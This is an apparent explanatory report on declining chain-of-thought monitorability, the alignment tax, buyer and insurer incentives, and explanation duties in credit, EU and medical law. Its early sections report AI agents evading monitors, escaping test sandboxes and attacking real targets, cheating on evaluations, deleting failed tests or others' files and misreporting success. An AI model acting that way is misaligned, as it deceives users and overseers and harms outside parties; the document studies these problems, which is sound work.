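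OpenAI's staff defended the model in different ways. Korbak attributed the decline to greater intelligence rather than "architecture changes", which Gizmodo thought almost certainly referred to recurrent depth. Korbak was still "deeply worried" and, The Stack reported, thought monitoring the chain of thought had no good substitute. Joshua Achiam, a colleague, argued that readable reasoning had always been too fragile to build a safety strategy on. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that a useful tool shouldn't be discarded early just because it would eventually break.

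Korbak's explanation is better for OpenAI's reputation than for the future of readable reasoning. Companies could agree to avoid a particular technique, but they are much less likely to agree to stop making models more intelligent, since customers pay for that.

### How fast models are coming to need less text

OpenAI's results became more worrying over the course of a year. In December 2025, it found that two of its large reinforcement learning runs had not materially reduced monitorability, though it warned that much larger runs might. In March 2026, it reported that models were surprisingly bad at controlling what they wrote in their reasoning. Larger models were somewhat better at it, but the ability fell quickly with more training after pretraining. Astra was an exception. In chains of thought of roughly 1,000 tokens, it followed instructions about what to write 60.9% of the time. GPT-5.6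 Sol had managed only 16.1% and GPT-5.5 just 1.7%.

A November study from the company, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), tracked how well models perform without written reasoning and how well they can control the reasoning they do write. Both abilities make monitoring harder. Better pretraining and some architecture changes improved the first, and reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase the second. Wang and colleagues call these abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that reasoning will become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

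The finding about pretraining matters most for the economics. Developers measure pretraining by perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of four means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. Developers spend enormous sums on lowering it. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) gathers evidence that models with lower perplexity are consistently better at working without written reasoning. If so, the industry's main method of improving its product also makes readable reasoning less informative, even if no company decides to abandon it.

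The best independent figures come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release. According to Ifeng Tech's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), AISI gave models mathematics problems and did not let them write any working. It rated each problem's difficulty by how long a strong competition student would need. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* separately tested Astra on a broader set of tasks to find the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

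| Estimate | Human time for tasks the model can do without written reasoning |
|---|---|
| Earlier models, AISI | 6 minutes at most |
| Astra, AISI, mathematics only | about 40 minutes |
| Astra, broader set of tasks | probably 15 to 40 minutes, with a range of 8 minutes to 1 hour |
| Forecast from data up to April 2026 | 7 minutes by 2028, 30 minutes by the end of the decade |

The forecast came from the researchers who designed the broader set of tasks, and even the low end of their range for Astra is above what they had expected for 2028. Their estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly every task in the set, which left few hard ones to measure it with. Any test problems in its training data would also inflate the result. A mathematics problem that takes a student 40 minutes is also very different from 40 minutes of office work, much of which is finding things out. Models still have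 to write down a great deal for jobs that take days.

AISI also tested monitors that see only a model's actions. In simulated attempts to escape a restricted computing environment under the weakest protection, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The tested version was a pre-release model with its safeguards off. It refused to take part in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all attempts that required the most complicated actions.

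This result matters because if monitors could reliably catch bad behaviour from actions alone, developers would lose little by letting reasoning text become uninformative. Actions and reasoning both seem to be getting harder to monitor, and not only at OpenAI. Google DeepMind has acknowledged that its Gemini 4 Argon model is less monitorable than earlier versions. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the AISI report behind these figures, found that some of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening faster than AISI had anticipated. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when bad behaviour is hard to hide or needs long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

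Pachocki adds that agent products make it harder to leave reasoning unsupervised. Agents now mix their reasoning with messages to customers, tools and other agents, and developers have to supervise those messages because customers see and depend on them.

### Can training restore it?

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage, developed with Christos Louizos and David Krueger, that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's output. The paper defines informativeness as mutual information, which is how much reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output. If a reader thinks a model is equally likely to approve or refuse a loan, the uncertainty is one bit. If the reasoning makes refusal 90% likely, the uncertainty falls to about 0.47 bits, so the reasoning has supplied about 0.53 bits.

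The method needs no human labels, and it avoids training the model against a monitor, a practice that could teach the model to fool the monitor. It improved monitorability in all three models the team tried, whose reasoning had become less monitorable in different ways. It also helped monitors predict unsafe answers from models whose reasoning nobody had made harder to monitor.

However, text can predict an answer without revealing its cause. A model might write that an applicant's finances look weak and then refuse the loan. That reasoning predicts the refusal well even if the model refused because of the applicant's nationality. Even so, the results suggest that the method helps in practice, and they make it harder to treat the decline as inevitable. A commercial developer would still have to pay for the extra training, and would need to know whether the improvement lasts through the large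 amounts of reinforcement learning that make its model competitive.

### Promises that bind nobody else

The 2025 joint paper recommends that developers preserve readable reasoning, measure it, and use the measurements in training and release decisions, but it doesn't commit any company to doing so. The Frontier Model Forum's brief is more specific about what developers might give up. It says they "might choose" not to make a change that would slightly increase a model's capability but leave its reasoning much less legible. It adds that other considerations may override this one, so a developer could make the change and still be following the advice.

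OpenAI went a little further when it released Astra, promising not to accept more loss of monitoring "beyond a limit". Gizmodo noted that the company didn't explain how it might define that limit. Without a number, nobody outside OpenAI can tell when the company has reached the limit. OpenAI also released Astra despite the loss it had already measured.

Even companies that want to keep the existing rule have broken it by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's admission that some of the models it used to score training runs had access to the reasoning text, which it had tried to avoid. Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis that the mistake had not damaged monitorability. Anthropic had made a similar mistake with several Claude models. If companies can miss their own violations, their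 competitors have little chance of spotting them.

draganover wants every frontier developer to publish how its models' ability to work without written reasoning changes with their perplexity, as OpenAI has done. Outsiders could then see whether a new model was far above the trend and ask whether a design change was responsible. During the argument over Astra, they had to choose between an anonymous source and OpenAI's statements. Developers could still use latent reasoning, but it would be harder to hide.

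Developers have selfish reasons to keep reasoning readable. Pachocki describes the text as extremely important for studying how OpenAI's models behave outside their training, and a company that can't tell why its agents fail will struggle to fix them. Suppose a developer spends $5 billion a year running its models, and latent reasoning would cut that by 20%. The developer would keep readable reasoning if the text saved it more than $1 billion a year in failures and research time. But its promise to do so wouldn't change a rival's incentive to adopt latent reasoning. If the rival did and lowered its prices, the first developer would also lose customers by holding out, so the text would have to save it more than $1 billion to be worth keeping.

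Pachocki, who works at one of the companies, reaches much the same conclusion. *An Alien Mind* calls for turning companies' voluntary safety frameworks into "widely mandated safety bars" that outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies would enforce. Unlike a voluntary promise, such a requirement would also apply to a developer's competitors.

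## Whether buyers will pay for transparency

A developer's promise to keep its systems' reasoning readable is fragile when rivals can save money by not keeping theirs readable. The promise would be much safer if customers paid extra for readable systems. According to the fourth premise of the argument from history, they won't, or at least they won't pay enough to make up for the difference in cost and performance.

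### Where the alignment tax comes from

Researchers call that difference the alignment tax when the money buys safety. Wiktionary traces the term to a 2019 talk by Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, who credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. In a 2017 essay, *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, Yudkowsky had measured the difference in time rather than money.

LessWrong's *alignment tax* describes the two extremes. If there is no tax, the aligned system performs as well as any other, so nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned one. If the tax is at its maximum, alignment removes all the performance, and the only choice is between an unaligned system and no system. For the cases in between, EA Forum's *alignment tax* lists Christiano's two approaches. Companies can be brought to accept the tax, by persuading them individually or helping them coordinate,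 or research can reduce it, as OpenAI's did when its step labels improved the choice of answers.

### The buyer's calculation

A company can decide whether to pay for transparency in the same way as it decides whether to install sprinklers. Let C be the extra yearly cost, L the loss from a serious failure, p₀ and p₁ the yearly chance of that failure without and with transparency, and s the share of the loss that the buyer bears. The buyer should pay when

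C < s(p₀ − p₁)L.

Suppose transparency costs $200,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $30 million failure from 2% to 1%, avoiding an expected loss of $300,000 a year. Buying it saves the buyer money only if the buyer bears more than two-thirds of that loss. A buyer who bears half would save only $150,000 and would decline, even though buying would leave everyone affected, taken together, $100,000 a year better off.

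Small companies often fall below that share. A start-up with $5 million in assets can't lose more than $5 million, however much harm it does, so transparency saves it at most $50,000 a year.

Side benefits can also change the answer. If the buyer who bears half the loss also saves $60,000 a year in debugging because the steps are readable, the net cost falls to $140,000 and that buyer should pay.

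The buyer also has to believe the numbers. By the usual statistical standards, reliably telling a 1% yearly failure rate from a 2% one takes about 2,300 company-years of records on each kind of system. No single customer has that much experience, so many buyers will decide based on price, which they can see.

### Why markets might prefer less supervision

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern makes an older argument that supervised systems will lose even if customers calculate perfectly. A tool AI only supplies information, such as a prediction, and people approve and carry out every action, while an agent AI acts by itself. Gwern argues that agents will be worth more because they don't have to wait for people and because they learn better, since a system that can choose its actions can also choose which data to study, which experiments to run and how long to think.

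If a model takes ten seconds to propose each step and a reviewer takes ten minutes to approve it, a 50-step job takes about eight and a half hours, compared with about eight minutes without the reviewer. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book on AI risk, says AI companies are making their models more agentic because it makes business sense and users want it.

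But whether a system is a tool or an agent doesn't determine whether it is transparent. Google's translation network is a tool whose workings nobody can read, while Elicit's agent writes its plan as a program that anyone can inspect. Gwern's point about speed counts against making a system wait for approval, but not against making it keep a record for someone to read later. His point about learning is harder to answer, at least for MONA, which deliberately avoids training a system on the long-run results of its actions.

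*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models the competitive worry mathematically. Teams race to build a powerful AI, and each chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI won't cause a disaster. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Suppose there are two teams, everyone knows the leader is 0.1 ahead in capability, and each team sees a rival's victory as no better than a disaster. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the other team can win by choosing just under 0.4, and it has nothing to lose by trying. To be sure of winning, the leader has to lower its safety level to 0.1, which leaves a 90% chance of disaster. If each team valued a rival's safe victory half as much as its own, the leader could choose 0.2 and still be sure of winning.

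In the model, safety always makes a team less likely to win. That assumption fits a race to build something first, but a customer who loses money whenever a product misbehaves will see some kinds of safety as a reason to buy it.

Businesses have also been slower to give up supervision than Gwern's argument might suggest. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026) examined customers of Ramp, which issues corporate payment cards. If agents were working around the clock, AI use would be spread more evenly over the week than other business activity, and weekend use would be rising. Neither was true. AI use held steady through the working week and fell sharply at the weekend, as card spending did. People evidently still start most of the work, though the pattern can't show whether they read what the model did.

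### When cheating costs the customer

Reward hacking is a safety problem, but for customers it is also a product defect. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. Constantin's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026) reports that all five frontier models AISI tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most did not admit it when asked.

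Severe cases are less common in everyday work. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real coding sessions for the research organisation Transluce and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2% of them and seriously evaded monitoring in about as many. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then told the user that the tests were converted. Its reasoning text mentioned the deletion, so anyone reading that text could have caught it.

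Suppose a company runs 10,000 such sessions a month, and 200 of them contain a serious misreport that costs $500 to put right, for a total of $100,000. Having employees who cost $100 an hour spend five minutes reading each session would cost about $83,000, which would barely be worthwhile even if they caught every misreport. A monitoring model might instead read all the sessions at ten cents each and pass 500 of them to employees. If those 500 included 160 of the misreports, the company would save $80,000 for a little over $5,000. Because the company bears the whole loss itself, it would have reason to pay for this monitoring even without a law or public spirit.

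Buyers have a clearer reason to pay for cheap monitoring of frequent, moderate losses than for more expensive kinds of transparency, because few failures are serious. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 complaints about AI agents from public posts. About 79% involved no real damage or a loss that was easy to recover from, and 3.4% involved irreversible or critical harm. These shares are rough, because a language model rated the complaints and nobody has verified them. But a buyer considering a $200,000 system would have to justify it mainly by the rare severe cases, which it knows least about.

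Customers also have trouble detecting the reward hacking they are paying to avoid. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, notes that detection usually depends on human inspection or on models acting as judges, and either can be unreliable. Efroni plants shortcuts in the test tasks so that software can tell when an agent takes one. Without such a measurement, a seller of honest agents can't prove that the agents are worth a higher price.

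### Do sales follow low cheating rates?

On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published such a measurement, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, and finished without reporting it. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes that case and gives most of the scores.

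| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The scores are imprecise, and Claude Opus 5.5's range of 1.2% to 7.8% means its exact rank tells us little, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is larger than any plausible error. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and sells private ones to AI developers. Its co-founder Zico Kolter hopes the tracker will start a "race to the top" in safety, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

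The best public sales figures come from OpenRouter, which gives customers access to models from many companies. Low cheating rates don't seem to have much effect on how much text a model processes there. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that six of the nine most used models in the week to 22 November were Chinese and handled 111 trillion tokens, against 19 trillion for the three American ones. Z.ai, whose GLM-5.3-Flash came third, is also one of the makers of the open-weight models that did badly in Gray Swan's test.

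The order changes when models are ranked by spending. 刘 (2026), in *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周*, points out that models from outside China still take most of the spending on the platform. Customers may be using cheap models for work where mistakes do little harm and paying more where they matter. Cawley (2026), in *UK small businesses are spending big on Anthropic*, puts OpenAI close behind Anthropic among small British firms. That would fit a preference for agents that cheat less, but OpenAI and Anthropic also sell some of the most capable models, and these figures can't separate the two explanations.

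A recent shift in spending went the other way, with Google overtaking Anthropic on OpenRouter on 30 November for the first time in 2026. Radar Digital's *Google surpasses Anthropic on OpenRouter for the first time in 2026* (2026) puts Google's share of the two companies' combined total at 51.5%, up more than ten percentage points in a week, after the launch of Gemini 4 Neon. Neon cheated in 8.0% of Gray Swan's runs, about twice the rate of Claude Fable 5.2. But Gray Swan published its results a day later, so these buyers hadn't seen them.

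Price clearly matters. EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that between January and mid-November the average price per token fell by 83%, while paid use grew 44-fold. OpenRouter's data leave out what companies buy directly from developers, which probably includes most of the high-stakes work, so the tracker's effect on sales may be hard to see even a year from now.

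A low cheating rate doesn't make a model transparent. GPT-6.2 Astra did best in the test, yet OpenAI had found that GPT-6 Astra, released two months earlier, was harder to monitor than its predecessor. A customer who wants honest results may be able to buy them from a company whose models are becoming less readable. Customers' dislike of cheating therefore supports transparency only while readable reasoning is the cheapest way to prevent or catch cheating.

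### Losses that fall on outsiders

Some failures mostly hurt people who never bought the product. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. They had exchanged more than 70,000 messages about how to deceive the test's automatic scorer. In August, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI models had attacked "real people and organizations" during British government tests.

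These agents were being tested, but a customer's agent could do the same. If the victims can't recover their losses, the buyer's share s falls. Once s is below two-thirds, the buyer in the earlier example stops paying, even with perfect information.

The incidents haven't put businesses off AI in general either. Ramp's customers spent a record amount on it in October, 1.65% more than in September (Kharazian, 2026, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*). Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) estimates that companies' spending on AI reached $177 billion this year, more than four times the previous year's market. Menlo has invested in Anthropic and has reason to prefer a large number, but spending has clearly risen.

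### What insurers could change

An insurer sees claims from thousands of companies, so it could learn how much transparency reduces losses, which no single buyer can do. If it charged one and a half times the expected loss, a company liable for the full $30 million would pay $900,000 a year without transparency and $450,000 with it, and would be willing to spend $200,000 to get the lower premium. If the insurer charges the same premium with or without transparency, an insured company gains nothing by being transparent. If the insurer excludes AI failures, the company bears the loss up to the value of its assets, so a large company has a strong reason to buy transparency and a small one has very little reason to.

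Some insurers moved early to exclude AI from their coverage. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, prepared optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators to let them exclude AI liabilities. An underwriter at another insurer, Mosaic, told the newspaper that language models were too much of a black box.

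Start-ups have begun to sell AI insurance with conditions. Armilla offers a policy through Lloyd's of London that pays out if an AI tool performs much worse than it did in its initial tests. AIUC ties its insurance to audits against its own standard, which requires companies to log what their AI systems do. These policies reward testing and records of actions, which an end-to-end system can supply as well as a process-based one.

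### What buyers ask for and what they buy

The US government, a very large customer, has also asked for documents about AI products rather than products whose steps its staff could read. In December 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies that buy language models to obtain acceptable-use policies and model cards, which describe a model and its test results. The main purpose was to check for political bias. The office also advised agencies against demanding sensitive details such as a model's weights.

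Surveys need more caution, because respondents can say yes without spending anything. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares two measures of whether companies use AI at all, a much simpler matter than transparency. In a McKinsey survey, nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisations regularly used AI. In Ramp's payment records, 55.9% of American businesses paid for an AI product in September. The samples differ and some people use free products, so exaggeration doesn't explain the whole gap, but the gap shows that survey answers can differ greatly from purchases.

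Even the stated demand for transparency is modest, since the teams that Pan and colleagues surveyed ranked compliance and governance well below technical performance. Companies' behavior is more encouraging. Customers pay for control over the steps and for a record of them, as those teams' short runs, Salesforce's scripts and Elicit's drug-company contracts show. They pay because these make today's models more reliable, and there is little sign so far that they would pay for readable reasoning inside each step.

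### A developer that paid unasked

Developers can also accept delays that no customer has asked for. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable.

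The six-week delay costs about $1.4 billion if the next model would bring in an extra $1 billion a month and those sales are lost rather than postponed. But it may have little effect on the race. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled it in December as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic is continuing its smaller experiments in the meantime, which probably explains part of the difference between six weeks and a few days.

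Other critics doubt that such restraint will last or that it is free of self-interest. In February, Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety criticised the company for this shortly before the delay. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the legislation Amodei proposed alongside the delay "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

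The delay is still evidence against the strongest form of the fourth premise, because a leading company chose to accept a noticeable alignment tax that no customer or law required. It is much weaker evidence about transparency, because a delay is a one-time cost, whereas a company bears the monitorability tax on every answer for as long as rivals sell cheaper ones. Amodei doesn't rely on goodwill either. The November essay asked political institutions for rules that would bind every frontier developer, even though Amodei had described those institutions as slow in *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

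## What the law requires: explanations, tests or traceable design

Pachocki and Amodei both ended up asking for a legal duty because a voluntary promise doesn't bind a company's rivals. How such a duty affects process-based AI depends on what it requires. Some laws require reasons for a decision. Others require test results showing that a system works, and a few require developers to trace every part of a design to a written requirement. A company can test an opaque model as easily as a readable one, and it can often compute reasons for the opaque model's decisions afterwards. Tracing is much harder, because nobody can say which requirement a single weight in a neural network serves.

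### How a scorecard produces reasons

Consumer credit is the best test of a duty to give reasons, because American lenders have had such a duty since the 1970s, along with plenty of data and a strong incentive to predict defaults better.

Their traditional tool is the scorecard. It asks perhaps a dozen questions about an applicant, gives points for each answer and compares the total with a pass mark. The points come from records of past borrowers. If the lender wants 20 points to represent a doubling of the odds of repayment, each answer is worth

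20 × log₂(share of good payers who gave it ÷ share of defaulters who gave it).

Suppose 30% of good payers had lived at their address for over five years, compared with 15% of defaulters. An applicant who answers "over five years" then gets 20 points. Lenders then adjust for overlap between questions, since people who stay at one address also tend to stay in one job.

Scorecards are a partial exception to the argument from history because, unlike expert systems, they are transparent without requiring much expert labour. Anyone can read a scorecard, but a computer works out most of it from data, so lenders never had to extract it from specialists rule by rule, as Digital did with XCON.

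When an American lender turns someone down, it has to state the "principal reasons". *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) traces this duty to 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which the government applies through Regulation B. A lender can't just tell applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually scored, and the lender can't leave out a principal one. But it need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can give a reason as brief as "length of residence".

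The commentary describes two acceptable ways to pick the reasons from a scorecard. One compares the applicant, factor by factor, with people who only just passed. With invented numbers, it works like this:

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of credit limit in use | 18 | 45 | −27 |
| Late payments | 40 | 62 | −22 |
| Time at address | 12 | 25 | −13 |
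| Time in job | 48 | 38 | +10 |
| Total | 118 | 170 | −52 |

The lender would put credit use first and late payments second. The other method compares the applicant with the averages for everyone who applied. If those averages were 40 for credit use and 66 for late payments, the differences would be −22 and −26, and the order would reverse. So even for a model that anyone can read, the main reason for a refusal depends partly on which comparison the lender chooses.

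### Did the law keep the scorecard alive?

Fair Isaac was selling scorecards by the late 1950s, well before the duty to name the principal reasons for each refusal existed, so the law didn't create them. British lenders also came to rely on scorecards, although British law imposed no such duty. Scorecards were cheap, easy to check, and good enough at predicting defaults to spread without legal help.

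The American rule probably made scorecards harder to replace. Its suggested methods assume that every factor has its own score, which is true of a scorecard but not of a neural network. A lender that adopted an opaque model had to find another way to produce reasons and hope regulators would accept it. However, lenders have recently adopted more complex machine learning models for credit scoring under the same duty, now that software can generate reasons for almost any model.

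### Reasons computed afterwards

The best-known software of this kind uses SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the facts that went into it. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of the explanations that European data protection law requires, shows SHAP's results for a declined applicant. The model's average score for "good credit" was 0.70, and this applicant scored 0.32. SHAP assigns each fact about the applicant a share of the 0.38 difference.

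Suppose the model used only two inputs, the length of the loan and the applicant's savings. It would give a score of 0.60 with loan length alone and 0.55 with savings alone. Loan length lowers the score by 0.10 (from 0.70 to 0.60) if it is added first, and by 0.23 (from 0.55 to 0.32) if it is added second. SHAP averages the two and gets 0.165. It gets 0.215 for savings in the same way, and the two shares add up to 0.38, the total drop from 0.70 to 0.32.

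The software estimates what the model would predict without knowing someone's savings by substituting other people's savings. The answer depends on whose savings it uses, and the substitution may produce applicants who couldn't exist, such as a student with a retired banker's portfolio. Researchers are still looking for better methods. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) adapts the logarithm behind scorecard points to models that add up the results of many small decision trees.

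A plausible explanation isn't enough if it hides the real reason for a decision. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* points out that the notices exist partly to discourage discrimination, and a lender that could give any innocent-sounding reason could turn people down for their race or sex without admitting it. SHAP calculates its shares from the model's own behaviour, so it is better than guesswork, but neither the applicant nor a regulator who has only the notice can check the calculation.

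Regulators used to press this point harder. In 2022 a CFPB circular warned lenders that they had to give specific reasons even if their model was too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately (summarized by the law firm Greenberg Traurig in *CFPB Circular 2022-03*). A second circular told lenders using AI not to rely on the checklist in the CFPB's sample forms when none of the listed reasons fitted (Consumer Finance Monitor, *CFPB revisits adverse action notice requirements when using artificial intelligence*, 2023). The CFPB withdrew the 2022 circular in May 2025 (National Consumer Law Center, entry for *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03*, 2022).

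The underlying duty survived, because circulars only interpret the regulation. None of the three changes to Regulation B that took effect in July 2026 affects the notices, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. But one of them removes the test that made lenders liable under the regulation for neutral-looking factors that hurt one group more than another, so lenders now have one less reason to want a model they can interpret.

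### Rudin's case for simple models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018), a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that lenders, courts and hospitals should use models that people can read instead of explaining opaque ones. An explanation that matched the opaque model in every case would be the model itself, so a simpler explanation must sometimes be wrong about what the model does. If it is right for 90% of applicants, the other 10% get a false account and can't tell that it is false.

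Rudin also disputes the assumption that readable models are less accurate. American courts have used COMPAS, a commercial product that may draw on more than 130 facts, to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. Rudin and colleagues trained a readable model that was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from a Florida county. It predicts a new arrest if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or has more than three previous offences.

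The argument is strongest for data like these, which come as a table of meaningful facts. It is much weaker for images, sound and ordinary text, where readable models have generally done far worse, although Rudin has built interpretable networks for some image tasks. Even on credit data, which are also tables, readable models are sometimes less accurate. In 2015, Lessmann and colleagues compared 41 methods on eight credit datasets and found that several predicted defaults better than logistic regression, the usual statistical basis of a scorecard.

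A small drop in defaults can save a large lender a lot of money. If a more complex model reduces defaults from 4.0% to 3.8% on $1 billion of loans, and the lender loses 60% of each defaulted loan, it saves $1.2 million. That could easily pay for software to generate the notices. A small lender with $20 million of loans would save $24,000 and might reasonably keep its scorecard.

Rudin proposed a legal ban on opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions where an equally accurate readable model exists. A milder rule would require companies that sell an opaque model to report how well readable models perform on the same task. Either rule would do more for transparency than a duty to give reasons, because it would apply to the choice of model. Neither Regulation B nor European data protection law contains such a rule.

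### The European right to an explanation

The European Union's main ruling on automated credit scoring concerned a phone contract worth €10 a month. An Austrian operator refused the customer the contract because of an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, even though her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitled her to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and an Austrian court asked the EU's Court of Justice what that meant in practice.

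The court ruled in February 2025, in case C-203/22, that a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it could be appropriate to tell customers how much different data would have changed the result. If a company claims the explanation contains trade secrets, it must show them to a court or regulator, which decides what the customer may see.

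This ruling helps process-based systems less than it seems to. A lender with an opaque model can change one fact, run the model again and report the result. The judgment also treats a detailed description of every step as insufficient, because an ordinary customer couldn't follow it. A vendor whose system keeps a perfect record of its reasoning would still have to write a short account of what mattered. The record would make that account easier to verify, which would help if a regulator asked for proof.

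The EU's AI Act adds stricter requirements for uses it classes as high-risk, including credit assessment. Companies must keep automatic logs, allow human oversight, and make a system transparent enough for the organisations using it to interpret its output. None of this requires a model whose internal steps people can read.

Most of these rules aren't in force yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026, mainly because the technical standards were late. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives two new dates:

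- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as recruitment and credit assessment.
- 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt from the rules until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A lender could therefore adopt an opaque model in 2027 and use it for years without having to comply.

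Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for companies, notes that this right applies even when a person makes the final decision, whereas the GDPR's rule covers only fully automated decisions. The right probably has little practical effect before December 2027, when the rules that define high-risk systems start to apply. The 2026 regulation didn't postpone Article 86 by name, but the article depends on those rules.

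Having readable rules doesn't exempt a system from the Act either. The 2026 regulation lists expert systems, alongside machine learning and generative AI, among the technologies that inspection bodies may need competence to assess. Only simple programs that follow human-written rules without drawing inferences, such as ordinary payroll software, fall outside the Act's definition of AI.

### Opaque systems that passed their tests

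Medical regulators have accepted opaque models for years. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system allowed to detect a disease without a specialist interpreting the result. It examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. In a trial of 900 patients at ten clinics, it correctly identified 87.4% of those with more than mild damage and 89.5% of those without.

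IDx-DR had a partly process-based design. Separate detectors looked for signs that eye doctors recognise, such as small haemorrhages, and another model combined their findings. But the company won authorisation on the trial results, and a single network with the same results could have been authorised on the same basis. By 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,000 AI devices. Most makers only had to show that their device was substantially equivalent to one already on sale, often by testing it on stored images. A 2022 law also lets manufacturers get planned updates approved in advance, which makes it easier to keep retraining a model.

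Since 2016, American law has not counted some software that advises doctors as a medical device if they can review the basis for each recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software. This gives makers a reason to explain recommendations, because avoiding FDA review could save them far more than they spend on showing the evidence. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, where neural networks have done best. It requires that doctors can check the software's advice, but not that they can follow the model's computation.

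Driverless cars face a similar test, spread over years of driving. In the US, manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, and the government doesn't approve designs before sale. States such as California issue permits in stages, first for tests with a safety driver, then for tests without one, and finally for public service. These permits depend on the car's behaviour and the company's safety evidence, so Waymo chose to keep readable intermediate outputs without being required to.

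Regulators permit driverless cars in stages because nobody can prove in advance that they are safe enough. Kalra and Paddock calculated in RAND's *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is lower than that of human drivers, who cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The calculation is ln(20) ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸). Waymo took until 2026 to drive nearly that far without anyone at the wheel, long after it first needed permission to start.

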